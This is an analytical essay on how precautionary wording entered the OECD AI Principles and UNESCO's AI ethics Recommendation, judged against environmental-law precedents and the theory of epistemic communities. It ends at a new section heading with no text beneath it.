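# Precautionary language in intergovernmental AI declarations and where it came from

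## What precautionary wording is, and what an epistemic community is

Precautionary language is wording that calls for action against a serious harm before scientists have settled whether the harm will happen. It is common in environmental agreements, and since 2019 governments have used something like it in several joint texts on artificial intelligence (AI). The main texts are the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies; the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture; and the statements from a series of summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Researchers also write scientific reports on AI for governments.

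Most of these texts have no legal force, but diplomats still bargain over their wording, and readers disagree about how much the wording matters and who put it there. One explanation is that it came from researchers who study severe harm from AI. Others are that it came from the older habits of international organisations, the interests of states and companies, or the compromises of ordinary drafting. Choosing between these explanations requires criteria from environmental law and philosophy for whether a sentence is precautionary, and criteria from political science for whether a group of experts shaped it.

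### Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration

The best-known precautionary text in international politics is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). *Five charges against the precautionary principle* (Sandin, Peterson and colleagues, 2002) traces the idea behind it back at least to German environmental legislation of the 1970s.

The first sentence of Principle 15 commits states to apply "the precautionary approach" widely, "according to their capabilities". Under the second, a lack of full scientific certainty "shall not" serve as an excuse for delaying cost-effective measures against environmental degradation if the threatened damage is "serious or irreversible". Stated without reference to the environment, the precautionary principle is that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against serious or irreversible harm.

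In 1999 the philosopher Per Sandin compared many formulations of the precautionary principle and found that most of those that prescribe action share four elements. Sandin and colleagues recast them as a conditional: if there is a threat, and the threat is uncertain, then some kind of action is mandatory. The drafter decides what each element covers, namely which hazards count, how much evidence short of certainty is enough, what measures follow, and how binding the duty to take them is. Any text can be tested on these four points.

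Principle 15 is more specific about the threat than about uncertainty or action. It sets a fairly high threshold for the threat, which must be of serious or irreversible damage to the environment. It applies whenever there is less than full scientific certainty, but it doesn't set the minimum evidence needed to trigger a response. Sandin and colleagues found the same gap in most formulations. A rare exception was the Swedish chemicals law of 1985, which required a "reasonable scientific foundation". Principle 15 also names no particular measure, and its condition of cost-effectiveness gives a reluctant government grounds for not acting.

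The second sentence of Principle 15 uses "shall," about as strong a verb as diplomats use, but only to forbid states from offering a particular excuse. Sandin and colleagues therefore class Principle 15 as an "argumentative" version of the precautionary principle, one that restricts what people may argue rather than prescribing what they must do. In their view, it bars little more than arguments from ignorance, which most logicians already reject, so it holds little philosophical interest.

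That judgment is too hasty when applied to politics. "We need more research first" is one of the most common reasons given for delay, and agreeing not to use it deprives those who want to wait of an argument. The philosopher Daniel Steel, as summarised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, infers that if uncertainty is no ground for inaction, governments also need decision procedures that work when nobody can supply probabilities, which conventional cost-benefit analysis often does not. Sandin and colleagues also pass over the first sentence of Principle 15, which gives a positive but vague instruction.

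The English text of the declaration has "precautionary approach", which sounds looser than "precautionary principle", but according to their footnotes the Swedish version has *försiktighetsprincipen*, the precautionary principle. A reader who draws strong conclusions from a single noun in one language may therefore be reading too closely.

### Weak forms, strong forms and ordinary risk management

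Principle 15 is a weak form of precaution because it rules out uncertainty as an excuse for delay but otherwise leaves states most of their freedom. In the strongest form, nobody may begin an activity until someone has shown it to be safe. At the Wingspread conference in 1998, around 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists from the United States, Canada and Europe wrote a statement that falls between the two, nearer the strongest form. It is a useful second case for the four-part test.

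The Wingspread Statement sets a lower threshold for threats than Rio does, since any threat of harm to human health or the environment is enough, serious or not. It calls for measures even where "some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically", which again leaves the minimum level of evidence open. It names no specific measure, but it requires an open and democratic process that includes the people affected and examines every alternative, including doing nothing. Its verb is "should", which is milder than Rio's "shall", but it applies that verb to taking measures and places the burden of proof on the proponent of the activity rather than the public. The principle is therefore stronger than Rio's despite the softer verb, though the statement had no power to bind anyone.

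Under a reversed burden of proof, the proponent has to show safety up to some threshold, whereas previously opponents had to show harm up to some threshold. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a common misconception that the proponent must prove absolute safety. The reversal also affects what people investigate, because a company has little reason to look for problems with its product if the product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise.

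Suppose a factory wants to discharge a new solvent into a river, and two of five laboratory studies have found deformed fish. Under what the economist Alan Randall calls ordinary risk management, officials estimate how bad each outcome would be and how likely it is. They price the outcomes, weight them by probability, and choose the policy with the highest expected net benefit. Because the five studies conflict, nobody can estimate the probabilities well, so officials either cannot finish the procedure or have to guess. A weak precautionary rule stops them from citing the unsettled science as a reason to delay action, although they may still decide that a filter costs too much. A strong rule prohibits the discharge until the factory has met some standard of proof.

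Suppose later studies show that the solvent does deform fish. A ban at that point is prevention, or action against a harm whose cause and likelihood are already known. Sandin and colleagues treat incomplete evidence as a precondition for precaution, so the same ban can be precaution in one year and prevention ten years later. Asbestos is the usual cautionary tale. Regulators disregarded the chance of lung disease while the causal link was unproven, and by the time researchers had established it, much of the damage could no longer be prevented. The distinction is useful for reading AI declarations because a sentence about harms that everyone already agrees are real, such as biased decisions or leaked personal data, can be firm and demanding without being precautionary.

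The strength of a precautionary principle also varies along more than one scale. Randall's general form of the principle has three thresholds: if the evidence for a threat above level T exceeds level E, a remedy more potent than R is required. A drafter can strengthen the principle by lowering E or T or by raising R, and can set one loosely and another strictly. Sandin and colleagues dislike the labels "weak" and "strong" for a different reason, because a rule about arguments and a rule about actions differ in kind, not degree. The labels are still useful, provided one remembers that a text can be weak in more than one way.

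A text that strongly calls for precaution may still leave open what to do. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives the example of a lake that seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, but the chemical will certainly harm animals that drink the water. Scientists are split into three camps, and nobody can say how likely each is to be right. Hansson scores the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to animals at −5.

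| | Treatment saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

One rule for such cases, maximin, picks the option with the least bad worst outcome. The worst outcome is −17 with treatment and −12 with doing nothing, so maximin favours doing nothing. Another rule, minimax regret, compares each result with the best available in the same column. Treatment is never more than 5 points worse than the alternative, while doing nothing is 7 points worse if the first camp is right, so minimax regret favours treatment. Hansson regards maximin as the properly precautionary rule, while Chisholm and Clarke argued for minimax regret in 1993. Because the two rules can lead to opposite choices, governments that promise each other to be precautionary without naming a measure have agreed on less than it seems.

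### What a declaration commits a state to

The fourth part of the test, how binding the duty is, depends on the kind of document as well as the verb. A treaty binds the states that consent to it, usually by ratification, and a state that breaks one commits a legal wrong. An international organisation adopts a recommendation under its own rules and addresses it to its members. They are politically expected to follow it, often with some reporting, but have no legal duty to comply. A declaration records views or intentions that governments share and also creates no legal duty. One collection of legal documents lists the Rio declaration (United Nations, 1992) with the entry "In force: not applicable".

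The precision of a precautionary text does not show whether it is legally binding. Principle 15 spells out a precautionary rule in a non-binding declaration. The Maastricht Treaty of the same year, which founded the European Union and binds its members, included the precautionary principle without defining it, as Sandin and colleagues point out. Some lawyers, including Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that precaution has since become a general principle of international law. This claim is contested, but if it is correct, the principle binds states whatever the status of any one declaration.

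Delegations fight over words with no legal force mostly because later drafters reuse them. Agreed language is the easiest to agree on again, and a delegation that wants to drop a phrase it accepted last year has to explain why. Handl (2012), in *Declaration of the United Nations Conference on the Human Environment*, identifies the Stockholm conference of 1972 and the Rio conference of 1992 as the first two global environmental conferences, and the Rio text opens by reaffirming the Stockholm one and undertaking to build on it. Reuse can also carry a phrase from a non-binding document into a binding one. In the South-East Atlantic fisheries convention of 2001, a treaty, states agreed to wording close to the Rio formula, under which they may not cite inadequate scientific information as a reason for postponing conservation measures or failing to take them. Similarly, the Council of Europe's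 Framework Convention on AI, adopted in May 2024 as the first binding treaty on the subject, builds on the OECD's non-binding recommendation, as Druzin and colleagues note.

Interested parties have also acted as if the wording matters. Between 1995 and 1999 the European Chemical Industry Council, a trade association, moved from a version of the precautionary principle that prescribed action to one that only restricted arguments. It would probably not have made the change if it had thought the wording had no effect. This evidence does not prove that declarations change what governments do, but it shows that companies and states have treated the phrasing as worth controlling, which is reason enough to ask who controlled it.

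### Epistemic communities

The political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, proposed one answer for technical subjects. An epistemic community is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policy needs. The members may come from different disciplines. What makes them a community is that they share four things:

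1. values, which give them a reason to act;
2. causal beliefs about what produces the problem, and so about which policies would lead to which results;
3. tests of validity, meaning criteria of their own for weighing and accepting evidence;
4. a policy enterprise, a set of practices aimed at the problem in the belief that human welfare will benefit.

Haas used this combination to distinguish epistemic communities from other groups that try to influence policy. Members of a profession may share methods and causal beliefs, but they have no common political aim. In Haas's example, economists as a whole are a profession, while Keynesians could be an epistemic community. Officials in a bureaucracy tend to defend its mission and budget. An interest group has a common aim but no shared causal understanding. Under Haas's test, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate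 if new findings undermined their causal beliefs, while an interest group would carry on. In the politics of whaling, whale specialists formed an epistemic community, but whaling industry managers and environmental campaigners did not.

Uncertainty is central to the theory, whereas many accounts of international politics begin from states that know their interests and pursue them with whatever power they have. A minister who does not understand how a chemical behaves in the stratosphere cannot tell which policy serves the country, who will gain or lose from it, or even who the natural allies are. The minister needs specialists to explain how the process works, and their account includes interpretation. By saying what causes what, they rule out some options and make others look obvious. Haas thought that governments often look for such help only after a crisis or shock. If the specialists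 then gain posts in ministries and international secretariats, their views can outlast the crisis.

Haas did not claim that ministers always consult experts in good faith. Some want backing for a policy they have already chosen, or someone to share the blame if it fails. Some use probability figures to justify waiting and watching, which Principle 15 was meant to discourage. In Haas's theory, how far states follow experts' preferences still depends heavily on the distribution of power among states. The theory concerns the influence of an epistemic community, which can persuade governments of a view its members share even if that view is wrong.

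Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that the concept had evolved little since the 1992 volume and that most studies had applied it only to groups of scientists. Haas had also allowed for social scientists and other professionals with a strong enough claim to knowledge that society values, so the narrowness came more from how the concept was applied than from how he defined it.

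The classic case is the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the hypothesis that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, release chlorine that destroys stratospheric ozone. The science stayed uncertain for years. Haas's study, *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), counts at least 192 chemical reactions and 48 photochemical processes in the stratosphere, but most models included only about 150 or fewer. The projections also depended heavily on economic assumptions. The predicted harm to public health was 90 percent greater if CFC emissions grew by 2.5 percent a year instead of 1.2 percent.

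Haas drew on more than 35 interviews and on files from the UN Environment Programme and the US State Department. He concluded that a transnational community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic policymakers had gathered the evidence, taken it to governments and manufacturers, and helped both write their policies. Its members used methods ranging from persuading individuals to capturing decision-making channels. Their influence on the United States and on DuPont, the largest CFC producer, was decisive because it changed the situation every other government and firm faced.

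Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty limiting CFCs, in September 1987. The following month, the Harvard chemist Michael McElroy told the US Congress that there was no longer reason to doubt that industrial chlorine played the main role in the Antarctic ozone losses. Because the treaty came first, it was an act of precaution, though a late one. According to Haas, a community of experts did much to bring it about.

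Falkner's (2005) *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* instead stresses the technological power of companies, because ozone depletion lent itself more than many environmental problems to a technical solution that firms could provide. Both accounts give DuPont a large part but differ over why it changed its position, and the change alone doesn't show which is right. A second difficulty is deciding who counts as a member of the community. A chart based on Haas's work, *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, includes Molina, Rowland, McElroy and other scientists, but also John Negroponte and Richard Benedick of the US State Department. Because the chart counts American negotiators as members, the finding that the community influenced American policy results partly from how the community is defined.

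*Do regimes matter?*, Haas's earlier work on pollution in the Mediterranean, describes a case in which the international plan to protect the sea came first. The plan gave a group of experts new standing, and they then steered their governments towards new objectives. Experts may therefore have considerable influence on later agreements even if they had little on the first.

### What would count as evidence of influence

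AI risk researchers mainly study severe harm from advanced AI, including misuse and loss of control, where people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Druzin and colleagues name the computer scientists Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the philosopher Nick Bostrom among those who have warned of an existential threat. They add that most experts who give this warning call the probability unclear rather than high.

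A resemblance between what members of an epistemic community write and what governments sign is not enough to show that the community shaped the text. Haas called the research techniques straightforward but painstaking. They involve identifying the members, working out what they believed from early publications, testimony and interviews, tracing what they did, identifying the outcomes their activity ruled out, and testing rival explanations. For a negotiated document, this requires four kinds of evidence.

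Vocabulary is the easiest evidence to collect and to overrate. A phrase is evidence of a particular group's influence only if the group used it first and other likely sources did not. "Serious or irreversible" in an AI text would prove nothing about AI researchers' influence, because any diplomat with environmental experience knows the phrase. A specialist term previously used only in technical papers on AI risk would be much better evidence. Even then, the term may have lost its original meaning when it was borrowed, so the four-part test applies to it too. A government can adopt researchers' name for a threat without accepting the action they attached to it.

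Access to the drafters shows that experts could have influenced the text. Haas suggested looking for experts whose names recur on delegation lists, and for the people who write background reports or brief diplomats. Attending the meeting is weaker evidence of influence than helping to write the draft. An early draft containing the experts' wording would be stronger evidence than either, but such drafts seldom become public.

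Timing can more easily rule out the claim that researchers were the source of official wording than establish it. If the wording appears in an official text before the researchers had published it or met anyone in government, they were not its source. If it appears shortly afterwards, they may have been, but an event that drew everyone's attention at the same time may also explain it. According to Haas, governments turn to experts after a shock, but they also turn to lobbyists, their own security services and any available wording from the last agreement.

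The last kind of evidence is what happens to the wording after the experts lose access. Haas recommended comparing periods before, during and after a community's activity, and places where it was active with places where it was not. If the wording disappears when the experts leave, their presence probably mattered, but their influence never became established in the institutions. Survival is harder to interpret, since the experts may have persuaded officials so fully that they now use the terms unprompted, or the terms may never have depended on the experts. Disappearance can also mislead, because a summit with a new host often gets a new agenda and a new guest list in the same year, and a host who cares less about a subject will drop both the phrase and the people who used it.

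## The OECD Principles and the UNESCO Recommendation

Governments agreed on the OECD Principles in 2019 and on the UNESCO Recommendation in 2021. Both original texts predate the Bletchley summit of November 2023, so they are a good record of how diplomats wrote about harm from AI before there were summits on AI safety. OECD ministers revised the Principles in May 2024, after Bletchley, so the revision has to count as a later document.

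### The OECD's safety principle of 2019

The OECD Council adopted the Principles as a recommendation on 22 May 2019. All 36 members signed up, as did Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). A month later the G20 leaders welcomed a set of AI principles based on the recommendation, which extended the approach to countries outside the OECD, including China and India.

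The original 2019 text of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* contains five principles for everyone involved with AI and five recommendations to governments. Most of its wording on harm is in Principle 1.4, on robustness, security and safety. Under this principle, AI systems should function appropriately "in conditions of normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions" and should not pose "unreasonable safety risk". Those who run them should keep enough records for others to trace how a result came about. They should also apply "a systematic risk management approach" to each phase of a system's life, covering risks such as privacy, digital security, safety and bias.

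"Unreasonable" is a familiar standard in product safety. The OECD's commentary *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* refers to consumer protection law and similar rules, which already identify unreasonable safety risks. It leaves governments to work out how far those rules apply to AI.

Such a standard relies on comparison. A bread knife can injure its user badly, but few people would call the risk unreasonable, because the user knows about it and a blunt knife would be useless. A toaster that catches fire in ordinary use poses an unreasonable risk even if fires are rare, because the manufacturer could have prevented them cheaply. The commentary similarly mentions the costs of protecting people from AI risks and notes that some uses require a higher standard of prevention than others. This is close to what Randall calls ordinary risk management. It works well when there are accident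 records and an established trade practice to compare with. A harm that has never happened has neither, so two governments could apply the standard honestly and reach opposite results.

In the preamble, the ministers acknowledged that future AI applications and their implications "may be hard to foresee". They did not go on to rule out uncertainty as an excuse for delay, as a drafter in the tradition of the Rio Declaration would have. They concluded instead that trustworthiness is "a key factor for the diffusion and adoption of AI systems", an argument in which safety matters partly because people won't use products they distrust. They also wanted a policy environment that "preserves economic incentives to innovate".

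The preamble states that much about AI is hard to foresee, yet Principle 1.4 covers foreseeable misuse. The phrase "other adverse conditions" could cover some unforeseen harms, but the text gives no instruction for a harm whose likelihood nobody can estimate. The five recommendations to governments are to invest in research, build up the digital ecosystem, prepare workers, cooperate with each other and support "an agile transition" from research to deployment. None is to hold back AI development or deployment. Whoever runs the system has the duty to manage risk, but that duty is weak because the text uses "should" and a recommendation has no legal force.

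### The experts behind the 2019 text

The OECD's digital economy committee agreed to form an expert group in May 2018. Between September 2018 and February 2019, the group met twice in Paris, once at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and once in Dubai. The OECD list of participants has 55 full members, 33 of whom came through the delegations of governments or the European Commission. The chair was a South Korean vice-minister. Business had four seats, two of them held by IBM and Microsoft staff, and trade unions had two. Civil society and technical bodies together had three. The other 13 members were invited experts.

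The list includes none of the four people Druzin and colleagues name as having warned of an existential threat (Russell, Hinton, Bengio and Bostrom), nor anyone from an institute devoted mainly to severe harm from AI. The closest are two of the invited experts, Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, and Verity Harding, co-lead of DeepMind's Ethics & Society unit. Both companies hoped to build very general AI and employed people who worked on its safety, but Clark and Harding held policy posts. If either pressed for language about extreme harm, none of it reached the adopted text.

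The OECD says the group's published deliberations "informed" the draft. They set out a common understanding of what an AI system is and a framework for the stages of its life. The committee, not the group, then developed the Recommendation in consultation with other OECD bodies and approved it at a special meeting in March 2019.

The preamble is a better guide to where the harm wording came from. It lists earlier OECD instruments on privacy, cryptography, consumer protection in online commerce, multinational enterprises and "Digital Security Risk Management". Most of Principle 1.4 comes from two of these fields. The idea of an unreasonable safety risk comes from consumer protection, and the systematic management of risk comes from digital security. The commentary recommends the OECD's other risk-management standards as guidance. An official could have written the whole principle from existing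 OECD documents, without any contact with AI risk researchers.

### The override clause of 2024

The OECD's revised Recommendation of May 2024 makes two changes to the safety principle that bear on precaution. The standard in the first clause now covers "unreasonable safety and/or security risks". Under a new second clause, mechanisms should be in place, "as appropriate", so that AI systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour" can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed". The revision also moves traceability and risk management to the principle on accountability and adds a reference elsewhere to intentional and unintentional misuse.

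"Undue" is close in meaning to "unreasonable". The Recommendation defines five terms, such as "AI system" and "stakeholders", but not harm or risk, so "undue harm" has to be read in its ordinary sense, as harm beyond what the circumstances justify. A fraud detector that wrongly freezes a few bank accounts for an hour may do harm that most customers would tolerate for the protection it gives them, but wrongly freezing thousands of accounts for a month is undue harm.

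Neither "undue" nor "unreasonable" sets a minimum severity. A trivial harm can be undue if it serves no purpose, and a small chance of an enormous harm can count as reasonable if the expected benefits are large enough. A government worried about catastrophe would want a term that singles out extreme harms for special treatment.

The new clause is more precautionary than anything in the 2019 version. It covers systems that "risk" causing harm and those that show undesired behaviour without causing any. The operator also has to install the mechanism before anyone knows whether the system will misbehave. But the clause requires only that systems can be overridden or retired. The qualifiers "as appropriate" and "as needed" leave the operator to judge when to do so. In its official background note, the OECD describes the mechanisms as working "by human interaction", but the clause omits those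 words, so an automatic cut-off would also satisfy it.

According to the OECD (2024) report that ministers based the revision on, the 2019 text remained "fit for purpose overall" but needed updating, particularly for generative AI. One update was to outline mechanisms for dealing with potential harm or undesired behaviour. The review included a December 2023 questionnaire for government delegates on the main risks of advanced AI models, with questions taken from an earlier survey of G7 countries. Delegates were therefore thinking about advanced AI when they revised the principle, though the official reasons for the override clause refer only to "safety concerns".

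### Larger harms in later OECD work

By July 2023 an AI risk researcher, Stuart Russell, also held a prominent position at the OECD. A concept note by the OECD (2023) lists him as one of three co-chairs of a new Expert Group on AI Futures, alongside Francesca Rossi, who led IBM's work on AI ethics, and Michael Schönstein, a German labour ministry official who had sat on the 2018–19 group. The co-chairs were to lead 90-minute meetings every six to eight weeks, mostly online, under a rule against attributing remarks to a speaker.

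The note is far more precautionary than the Principles. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), the stage at which AI systems could exceed human intelligence across a broad range of activities. According to the note, views differ on "the likelihood and timing of AGI", but there is "broad consensus among experts" that governments should plan for the possibility, with "its risks mitigated well ahead of its development". This passage contains all the elements of the four-part test: a threat, an open admission of uncertainty, and action that should come early. However, the proposed action is vague, and the note has even less force than a recommendation because no government signed it. It also provides no survey or citation for the "broad consensus among experts".

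The only evidence linking Russell's appointment to the override clause ten months later is the timing and the subject of Russell's research, which includes how to design machines that people can always switch off. The OECD credits the revision to its digital policy committee and the working party of government delegates beneath it, while the futures group only gave informal advice. The language could also have come from ordinary engineering. The 2019 text already described the decision to "retire" an AI system as part of its life cycle, and factory machines had emergency stops long before anyone studied AI risk. Only a draft or a participant's account could settle whether the two are connected.

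The OECD paper *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (May 2024) distinguishes an AI incident, where a system has led to harm, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to an incident. Serious incidents include deaths and the serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. These categories help officials record and compare events but do not oblige anyone to act, although a precautionary rule would need an evidential threshold like "could plausibly".

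The futures group published its main findings in November 2024. Its ten priority risks included races that lead developers to invest too little in safety, and unexpected harm from inadequate methods of aligning AI with human values. In 2025 the OECD followed its definitions with a common framework for reporting incidents. The OECD has not added any of this vocabulary to the Principles. The version in its 2026 compendium of legal instruments is still the one that ministers adopted in May 2024, which does not mention disasters, AGI or catastrophic harm.

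### UNESCO on harm, irreversibility and the environment

UNESCO's General Conference adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* on 23 November 2021. The printed edition (2022) has well over 100 numbered paragraphs, and its wording on harm is broader and stronger than the OECD's.

Paragraph 25 of the UNESCO Recommendation, under the heading "Proportionality and Do No Harm", limits AI to what is necessary for a legitimate aim. Where there is "possible occurrence of any harm" to people, human rights, communities, society or the environment, it says there should be risk assessment and "measures in order to preclude the occurrence of such harm". On its face this goes well beyond Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, because it covers any possible harm, not only serious harm, and calls for preventive action rather than only ruling out scientific uncertainty as an excuse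 for delay.

Taken literally, the paragraph is unworkable, because almost any use of AI might harm somebody slightly. Presumably governments are meant to read the second half in light of the first and choose measures in proportion to the harm. The paragraph does not contain the word "precaution", and its only reference to scientific uncertainty is the word "possible". A lawyer could defend it as a plain duty of care, but judged by its parts, it is the most precautionary general clause in either instrument.

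Under paragraph 26 of the UNESCO Recommendation, "final human determination should apply" where a decision is understood to have an impact that is "irreversible or difficult to reverse", or where it may involve life and death. Paragraph 36 adds that "as a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems". Irreversibility here determines who makes the decision, and it applies when the effect is already "understood". Its role is therefore different from its role in the Rio Declaration, although the shared reference to irreversible effects makes these passages sound precautionary. A doctor who takes the final decision to withdraw treatment satisfies paragraph 26 even if the outcome is certain.

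The UNESCO Recommendation uses the word "precaution" in passages on the environment. Under paragraph 18, everyone involved with an AI system must comply with law, standards and practices, "such as precaution", that exist to protect the environment. Paragraph 86 is more demanding. It says governments should ensure that developers favour efficient AI methods, because some methods consume a lot of data and energy. It also calls for requirements for evidence that an application will have its intended effect, or that its safeguards help to justify its use. If this evidence cannot be provided, "the precautionary principle must be favoured", and where the environmental damage is disproportionate, "AI should not be used".

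This comes close to reversing the burden of proof, as in the Wingspread Statement, because missing evidence counts against the application. "Must" is also stronger than the "should" used in most of the text. The sentence's scope is less clear. On its own, it could cover any AI application whose benefits are unproven, but it appears in a paragraph about resource use within a chapter on the environment, so it seems more natural to read it as covering only environmental harm. "Must be favoured" is also an odd phrase, because a government can favour a principle and still decide against it.

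If a port city used an AI system to decide when to close its flood barrier, the 2019 OECD text would require the operator to manage the risks and keep them within reasonable limits. The 2024 version adds that there should be a way to override the system or take it out of service. Paragraph 25 of the UNESCO Recommendation calls for an assessment and for measures against a possible failure, and paragraph 26 gives the final decision to a person, because people could drown. Of the UNESCO paragraphs that apply here, only paragraph 86 names the precautionary principle, and on its natural reading it concerns whether the system forecasts storm surges well enough to justify the electricity it uses.

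Under paragraph 51 of the UNESCO Recommendation, developers should broadly test systems identified as "potential risks to human rights" before releasing them on the market, including in real-world conditions if necessary. This is a specific measure to be taken before any harm has occurred, in response to a risk that is only potential.

| Passage | Threat | Uncertainty | Action | Wording of the duty |
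|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD 1.4 (2019) | "Unreasonable" safety risk | Foreseeable misuse; otherwise little guidance | Risk management and records | "Should" |
| OECD 1.4 (2024) | "Undue" harm or undesired behaviour | A risk is enough | Means to override, repair or retire the system | "Should", "as appropriate" |
| UNESCO 25 | Any harm | Harm need only be possible | Risk assessment; measures to preclude harm | "Should" |
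| UNESCO 26 | Irreversible effects; life and death | Not required | Human takes the final decision | "Should" |
| UNESCO 51 | Risk to human rights | Risk need only be potential | Testing before release | "Should" |
| UNESCO 86 | Mainly environmental harm | Missing evidence is the trigger | Favour the precautionary principle | "Must" |

### From the experts' draft to the adopted text

The early drafts of UNESCO's Recommendation are public, which is rare for a negotiated text. In March 2020 UNESCO's Director-General appointed 24 independent experts, taking geographical balance into account. They produced a first version by mid-May and revised it by September, after a public consultation that drew more than 50,000 comments. Member states then sent written comments, which the secretariat worked into the text, and government delegates negotiated it in April and June 2021.

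| | First version, May 2020 | Revised draft, September 2020 | Adopted text, November 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in general | Avoid "unintended harms" | Assess and preclude any possible harm to people or the environment | The same, extended to human rights, communities and society |
| Grave decisions | Humans keep ultimate responsibility | A human decides on life and death | A human also decides where effects are irreversible |
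| Precaution | Absent from the environmental paragraphs | One mention, as an environmental practice | Also "the precautionary principle must be favoured" |
| Catastrophe | Research to avoid "catastrophic harms" | Gone from the safety paragraph | Not restored |

The last row is the most relevant to who shaped the wording. UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020) called for continuous support for strategic research on the risks of different approaches to "long-term AI", in order "to avoid catastrophic harms". This sounds much more like AI risk research than like environmental law or consumer protection. At least one of the experts had evidently read about long-term risk, though the draft does not attribute the sentence to anyone.

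UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the September revision, dropped "long-term AI" and "catastrophic harms" but kept research on "potential safety and security risks". The experts made this change before sending the draft to governments for comment, so diplomats cannot have negotiated the wording out, though officials may have objected to it during the consultation. A likely reason for the change is that the draft's stated aim was to address features of AI on which there was "large international consensus", and in 2020 there was no such consensus about catastrophe. The only remaining reference to the long term was in a passage on how AI might come to challenge people's sense of their own experience and agency.

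As the reference to catastrophe was dropped, other wording on harm became firmer. The September 2020 draft introduced the "do no harm" heading, the duty to preclude possible harm and the first mention of precaution. Pre-release testing, the rule on irreversible decisions and the sentence on the precautionary principle were added between then and adoption. Governments were involved by that stage, so diplomats did not simply dilute a cautious expert text.

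Governments weakened some passages. The September draft listed "weaponization" among the ethical issues that AI raises, but the adopted text lists "security and policing" and "dual use" instead. It also omits a call for states to develop an international legal framework.

UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) summarizes the negotiations. About 300 people took part, representing 102 member states and 49 observers. Between the two formal sessions, delegates spent more than 40 hours on over 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs. In the first session they could not agree on the "do no harm" paragraph (25) and put it in brackets to mark it as disputed. In the second they withdrew their amendments and approved the original text. The rapporteur recorded disagreements over gender diversity, whistle-blowers and the UN Charter, but none over the precautionary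 principle. Delegates may not have objected to the sentence in paragraph 86, or the report may have left their objections out.

Russia proposed adding that states would apply the Recommendation "on a voluntary basis". Several delegations thought this was obvious, but all agreed to it. When they came to the passage on the role of business, they decided not to weaken the language too much, partly because they had just made explicit that the Recommendation was voluntary. This helps to explain the "must" in paragraph 86, since delegates who know that a text cannot bind them have less reason to resist a forceful verb. The preamble also states that dealing with risks "should not hamper innovation and development", an assurance that the experts had included, in slightly different words, since the first version.

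### UNESCO's own definition of precaution

UNESCO had been working on precaution long before it took up AI. Its World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology (COMEST) set up an expert group to sort out the many versions of the precautionary principle. The Spanish edition of the group's report, UNESCO's *Informe del Grupo de Expertos sobre el principio precautorio* (2005), opens with the rapid development of science and technology in general and the growing possibilities and challenges it brings, so UNESCO already saw precaution as more than an environmental matter.

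New World Encyclopedia's *Precautionary principle* calls COMEST's definition a compromise designed to meet criticisms of earlier versions. Under this definition, "actions shall be taken" to prevent or reduce morally unacceptable harm that human activities might cause, if the harm is "scientifically plausible but uncertain". In a presentation that quotes both this definition and Principle 15, Hattingh points out that the Rio text contains a triple negative; COMEST's version does not.

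The group's definition also fills two gaps in the Rio Declaration. It requires the harm to be "scientifically plausible", a minimum level of evidence that rules out pure speculation. It also requires the harm to be "morally unacceptable", which the group defined as harm that threatens human life or health, is serious and effectively irreversible, is unfair to present or future generations, or is imposed without adequately considering the human rights of the people affected. The response should be proportional to the potential harm and chosen through a participatory process.

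Much of this recurs in the AI Recommendation, which mentions life and death, irreversible effects, human rights, future generations and proportionality. The institutional connection is also close. The Recommendation refers to a preliminary study of AI ethics that COMEST produced in 2019, and the secretariat's section for bioethics and the ethics of science supported the drafting experts.

Even so, the 2005 report may not be the direct source. The preamble cites some two dozen earlier instruments but not the report, proportionality is also a staple of human rights law, and the drafters could have taken irreversibility from the Rio Declaration. The drafts suggest a closer source, UNESCO's Declaration of Ethical Principles in relation to Climate Change (2017), which has an article on the precautionary approach. The preamble of May 2020 does not cite this declaration, but the preamble of September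 does, and "precaution" first appears in the September draft. The timing is not proof, but it fits the word's placement among the environmental paragraphs. In either case, the drafters were borrowing from a UNESCO text.

The Recommendation invokes "the precautionary principle" without defining it, so the source of the definition matters to anyone applying paragraph 86. EPRS (2015), a paper from the European Parliament's research service, found no universally accepted definition and noted that the European Commission, UNESCO and the European Environment Agency had each proposed their own. A government that follows COMEST has a positive duty to act once harm is plausible, while one that follows Rio is only barred from using scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone action.

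### Harm wording before the 2023 summit

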